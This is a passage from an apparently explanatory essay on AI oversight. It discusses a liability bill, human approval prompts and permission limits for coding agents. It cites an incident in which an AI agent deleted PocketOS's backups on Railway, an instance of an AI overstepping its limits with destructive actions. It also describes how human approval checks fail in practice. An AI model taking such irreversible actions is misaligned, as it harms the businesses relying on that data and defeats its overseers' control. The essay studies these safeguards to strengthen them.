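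The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress with one Republican backer, would change the incentives without prescribing a form of oversight. According to the news outlet Transformer, in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), it would make AI developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If it passed, most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

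Liability would change the incentives in Gwern's economic argument. A company that removes approval prompts lets its customers work faster, while much of the cost of a rare disaster may fall on someone else. If the developer had to pay for the damage, it would have a reason to add whatever prevents the most harm for the least money. Given the evidence about approval rates, that would often be a better sandbox or an account with fewer permissions rather than another prompt.

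Much would depend on the definitions. Crane, PocketOS's founder, was using an Anthropic model in Cursor's editor on data that Railway hosted. PocketOS was a customer, so it might not count as a third party, although the rental businesses that depended on its records might. A court would also have to decide whether an action was unintended when the user had turned off approval prompts or approved the command without reading it.

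### Where the limit has to be

Whether an AI is a text-only tool depends on the software around it. A company can release a model that only answers questions, and a customer can connect it to a shell with one line of script. Training the model better can't remove this weakness, which Bengio and colleagues admit in Scientist AI. Karnofsky was right that programmers can separate advice from execution, but that also makes it easy to join them again.

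The evidence weighs heavily against the version of the tool argument that considers a system safe because a person will read each output before acting on it. Many users turned the prompts off, and in Anthropic's experiment the testers who saw a dangerous command usually approved it. Neither result depends on the disputed productivity figures. The argument is stronger when the person's whole job is to judge the advice and they have time to do it, as with the engineers who carry out an agent's recommended fixes themselves.

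Limits outside the model hold up much better. A read-only database account still works at 3 a.m. or after 500 approval prompts, whatever the model outputs. It can still fail if someone sets its permissions too loosely, and the commercial pressure that removed approval prompts will also push companies to loosen these limits. But whoever loosens a limit decides once, with time to think, and a company can require a second person to agree. PocketOS would have kept its backups, even with nobody watching, if the agent's access to Railway hadn't included permission to delete them.
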